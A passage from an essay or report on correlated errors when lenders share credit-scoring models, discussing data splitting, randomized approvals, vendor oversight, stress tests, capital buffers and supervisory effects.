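Splitting means training each model on its own random share of the records. Two halves give two models whose mistakes about a given applicant are independent, and in the paper's setting, the average rate at which both fail can be lower than the worst-case error rate of a single model trained on all the records. If five lenders use models from only two halves, an applicant whom each model has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting has a 1% chance of being refused by all five. But each model is trained on fewer records.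 Halving the data makes the standard errors of estimates about 41% larger, and splitting it five ways more than doubles them.

This result assumes that some available rule would classify everyone correctly. No such rule exists in lending, where good borrowers sometimes default through bad luck. Without the assumption, splitting the data may achieve little. If two models trained on separate halves each misjudge 10% of people on average, the share misjudged by both could be between 1% and 10%. It is 1% if everyone is equally hard to judge, and 10% if both models always misjudge the same people.

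There are some failures that no training method can prevent. Suppose sound businesses of a rare type make up 0.1% of borrowers. A sample of 1,000 loans has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and every model trained on it may then reject them all, however many random seeds the developer uses. With 5,000 loans, the chance falls to 0.7%. The paper proves more generally that, in the worst case, reducing the chance of joint failure to γ requires the amount of data to grow in proportion to ln(1/γ). It also warns that running many models without independent data gives "false security".

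Selective labels make the problem worse in lending than in the theorem. More data helps only if the missing group has some chance of appearing in it. If every lender refuses such businesses, even a file of five million loans will include none of them.

No lender or supervisor appears to have tried these methods. They might be most practical for a vendor, which could give each customer a model trained from a different seed or on a different share of the vendor's data. Testing whether this reduces joint refusals would cost little. But a vendor that advertises its accuracy may hesitate to sell some customers a slightly weaker model than it could have built.

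### Lending at random near the threshold

Yang and colleagues propose random approvals, but the main obstacle is that each lender can wait for a rival to pay for the experiment. A supervisor could remove this obstacle by requiring every lender to take part or by splitting the cost among them all.

Suppose 10,000 applicants a year have estimated PDs between 10% and 15%, just above the usual threshold, and the scheme lends 100 each to a random 2% of them. If their true average PD is 12.5%, the 200 loans lose 250 in total, or 1.25% of the money lent. If it is 4%, they earn 600. With a true average of 12.5%, the default rate among 200 loans would typically be within 2.3 percentage points of that figure, so the lenders could tell the two cases apart after one year.

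Random approvals also reduce exclusion immediately, before lenders learn anything from the results. If each of five lenders independently approves 10% of the people it would otherwise refuse, someone whom all five models reject has a 41% chance of at least one offer, since 1 − 0.9⁵ is 0.41. The same arithmetic applies to bad borrowers, so lenders that each regard 10% as a modest experiment might together offer credit to about two in five of the riskiest applicants in the scheme. A supervisor would therefore need to set the rate for the market as a whole. At 2% per lender, the chance of at least one offer falls to 9.6%.

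The strongest objection is ethical, because a lottery treats identical applicants differently, and a person who gets a loan they can't repay may be worse off than one who was refused. Small loans and a minimum standard of creditworthiness reduce that harm. Lending without a lottery can also harm applicants, since a creditworthy applicant refused through an error shared across lenders can't prove that they would have repaid.

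### Oversight of shared vendors

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, European authorities can already directly oversee technology companies that they designate as critical to the financial sector. The law mainly addresses outages, cyberattacks and similar disruptions, but a credit-scoring service could run without interruption for years and still give every lender the same wrong probability of default.

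Supervisors would need different powers to oversee the quality of a shared model. They could require vendors to report when they change a model, what data they trained it on and how approvals differ afterwards. They could also require vendors to release large changes in stages. A vendor with 90 customers might give an update to ten lenders first and compare their approvals with those of the other 80 before continuing. A staged release might have exposed part of the monthly noise in Upstart's model in 2025 before it reached the whole platform. It would not reveal errors that show up only in defaults, which take a year or more to appear, and it would delay fixes for known mistakes.

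When lenders build on a shared component, uncertainty about its quality makes their mistakes more correlated. *Monoculture Robust Learning* explains why for a pretrained base model. Suppose a base is equally likely to be good, with a 2% chance of leading a lender to misjudge a certain applicant, or bad, with an 18% chance. Each lender's average chance of misjudging the applicant is 10%, whether or not the lenders share a base. If five lenders use separate bases, all five misjudge the applicant 0.001% of the time. If they share one, all five do so about 0.0094% of the time, roughly nine times as often, even though each lender does the rest of its training independently.

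Adding vendors will reduce herding risk only if their scores differ in substance. In July 2025, the US regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac announced that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0, a rival to the long-standard FICO score, for mortgages they sell to the two companies. This ends one company's monopoly, but both scores rely on files from the same three credit bureaus, so a false record in a bureau's file can lower both.

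A choice of scores also creates an opportunity to pick the more flattering one. If two equally accurate scores have errors with a correlation of ρ, the higher of them overstates the borrower's quality on average by

√((1 − ρ)/π)

standard deviations of the error. That is 0.25 at a correlation of 0.8 and 0.40 at 0.5. The more independent the scores are, the more a lender can gain by choosing between them, so a supervisor who opens the market to competing scores would want lenders to commit to one in advance or use both.

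### Preparing for a shared mistake

The remaining measures are meant for shared errors that go unnoticed. In a stress test, supervisors estimate how banks would fare in a crisis, usually a deep recession. They could also test for a model failure, using the Bank of England's example of many firms mispricing the same loans as the scenario.

The supervisor would choose a class of borrowers, such as firms with four or more lenders, and raise their PD at every bank at once. In the earlier case, where the estimated PD is 2% and the true PD is 4%, these loans lose 12.3 per 100 lent in a one-in-a-thousand year, instead of the expected 7.9. If they make up a quarter of a bank's lending, the extra loss is 1.1 per 100 of all its loans. A bank that had capital of 8 for every 100 of loans now has 6.9, and if it must keep capital at 8% of loans, it has to cut lending by about 13 per 100. If only one bank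 did this, its rivals could lend to the borrowers it dropped, so the test should require every bank to cut at the same time and then count the firms that can't refinance.

Such a test takes little extra work, since supervisors already run stress tests and can add the error to existing data. But someone has to guess which borrowers the models misjudge and by how much, and the worst error may be one that nobody has thought of.

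Capital is a more general defence. The earlier example implies that banks would need an extra 3.5 of capital for every 100 lent to cover the error. If capital costs a bank seven percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the extra capital would add about 0.25 percentage points to the interest rate on those loans. Good borrowers would pay this extra interest every year, whether or not the error existed.

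Many countries already have a buffer that supervisors can raise when credit grows too fast and release in a downturn, so that banks can absorb losses without cutting loans. Supervisors usually set it as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, which count safer loans for less. If banks use their own models and those models all underestimate risk, the shared error also shrinks the buffer that should protect against it. At an estimated PD of 2%, a loan of 100 counts as about 88, and a buffer of 2.5% comes to 2.2. At the true PD of 4%, the loan would count as about 131, and the buffer would be 3.3. A leverage ratio avoids this problem because it requires capital in proportion to total lending, regardless of estimated risk. But it encourages banks to prefer risky loans, which pay more and require no more capital than safe ones.

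Supervisors could also limit how much of a market relies on one model or dataset, just as existing rules limit how much a bank can lend to one borrower. A maximum share of 25% would ensure at least four models. But if the correlation between them were 0.4, four models would provide only about as much variety as 1.8 independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of models. The limit would also prevent some lenders from using the most accurate model, and small lenders that can't build their own might lose access first.

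Capital protects banks better than it protects borrowers who need to refinance. For these borrowers, much depends on how lenders respond to signs of trouble. The FSB draft describes a large regional bank that uses machine learning to spot small firms with worsening cash flow. In 2022, the bank identified over 95% of the loans that went bad, and did so at least three months before the firms had trouble repaying. It contacted firms at risk and offered some new repayment schedules or credit terms. More than 80% of the firms it had identified avoided default.

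That outcome is encouraging, because the same alert could have led the bank to withdraw, but it doesn't show how many firms the bank saved. If 25% of those firms would have defaulted without help and 20% did with it, the programme prevented only a fifth of the defaults, and most of the firms that avoided default would have done so anyway. The case also involves only one bank. If a firm has three lenders and all three models flag it, a new repayment schedule from one lender may only free up cash for the other two to take. Supervisors could encourage lenders to negotiate together in such cases, though competition law limits what rivals may agree.

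### When supervision makes lenders alike

Supervisors can create uniformity while trying to improve each lender, and several of the FSB's practices could have this effect. One is to favour explainable models where appropriate, which in credit often means logistic regression. If a supervisor pressed every bank towards regression, the resulting models might be easier to inspect but less accurate and more alike than random forests, as in the census experiment by Jo and colleagues. Explainability still has value, because an analyst who can read a model may notice that it raises scores for higher network degree without good reason.

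Better data has a similar side effect. When lenders clean their own records, they remove their private errors but not an error in a shared bureau file. Each lender can then become more accurate even as the number of good applicants refused by every lender rises, as in the five-lender example. The sensible response is still to improve the data, but with more effort on the shared sources, since each correction there improves every lender's model and also lowers ρ.

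Benchmarking puts a subtler pressure on banks to produce similar estimates, because European supervisors investigate outliers and a bank can avoid questions by moving towards the average. An outlier may have a poor model, or it may be the only bank that has noticed a problem. Supervisors could reduce the pressure by comparing an unusual estimate with later defaults before asking the bank to change it. For loans that rarely default, this may take years, and a bank with a bad model could hold too little capital in the meantime.

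These effects lend some support to the industry's preference for principles over detailed rules, whatever its motives. Lenders can meet a requirement to pass certain tests in different ways, but a list of approved methods restricts their choice. Freedom to choose won't produce variety on its own, though, because small lenders are each likely to buy the cheapest good model.
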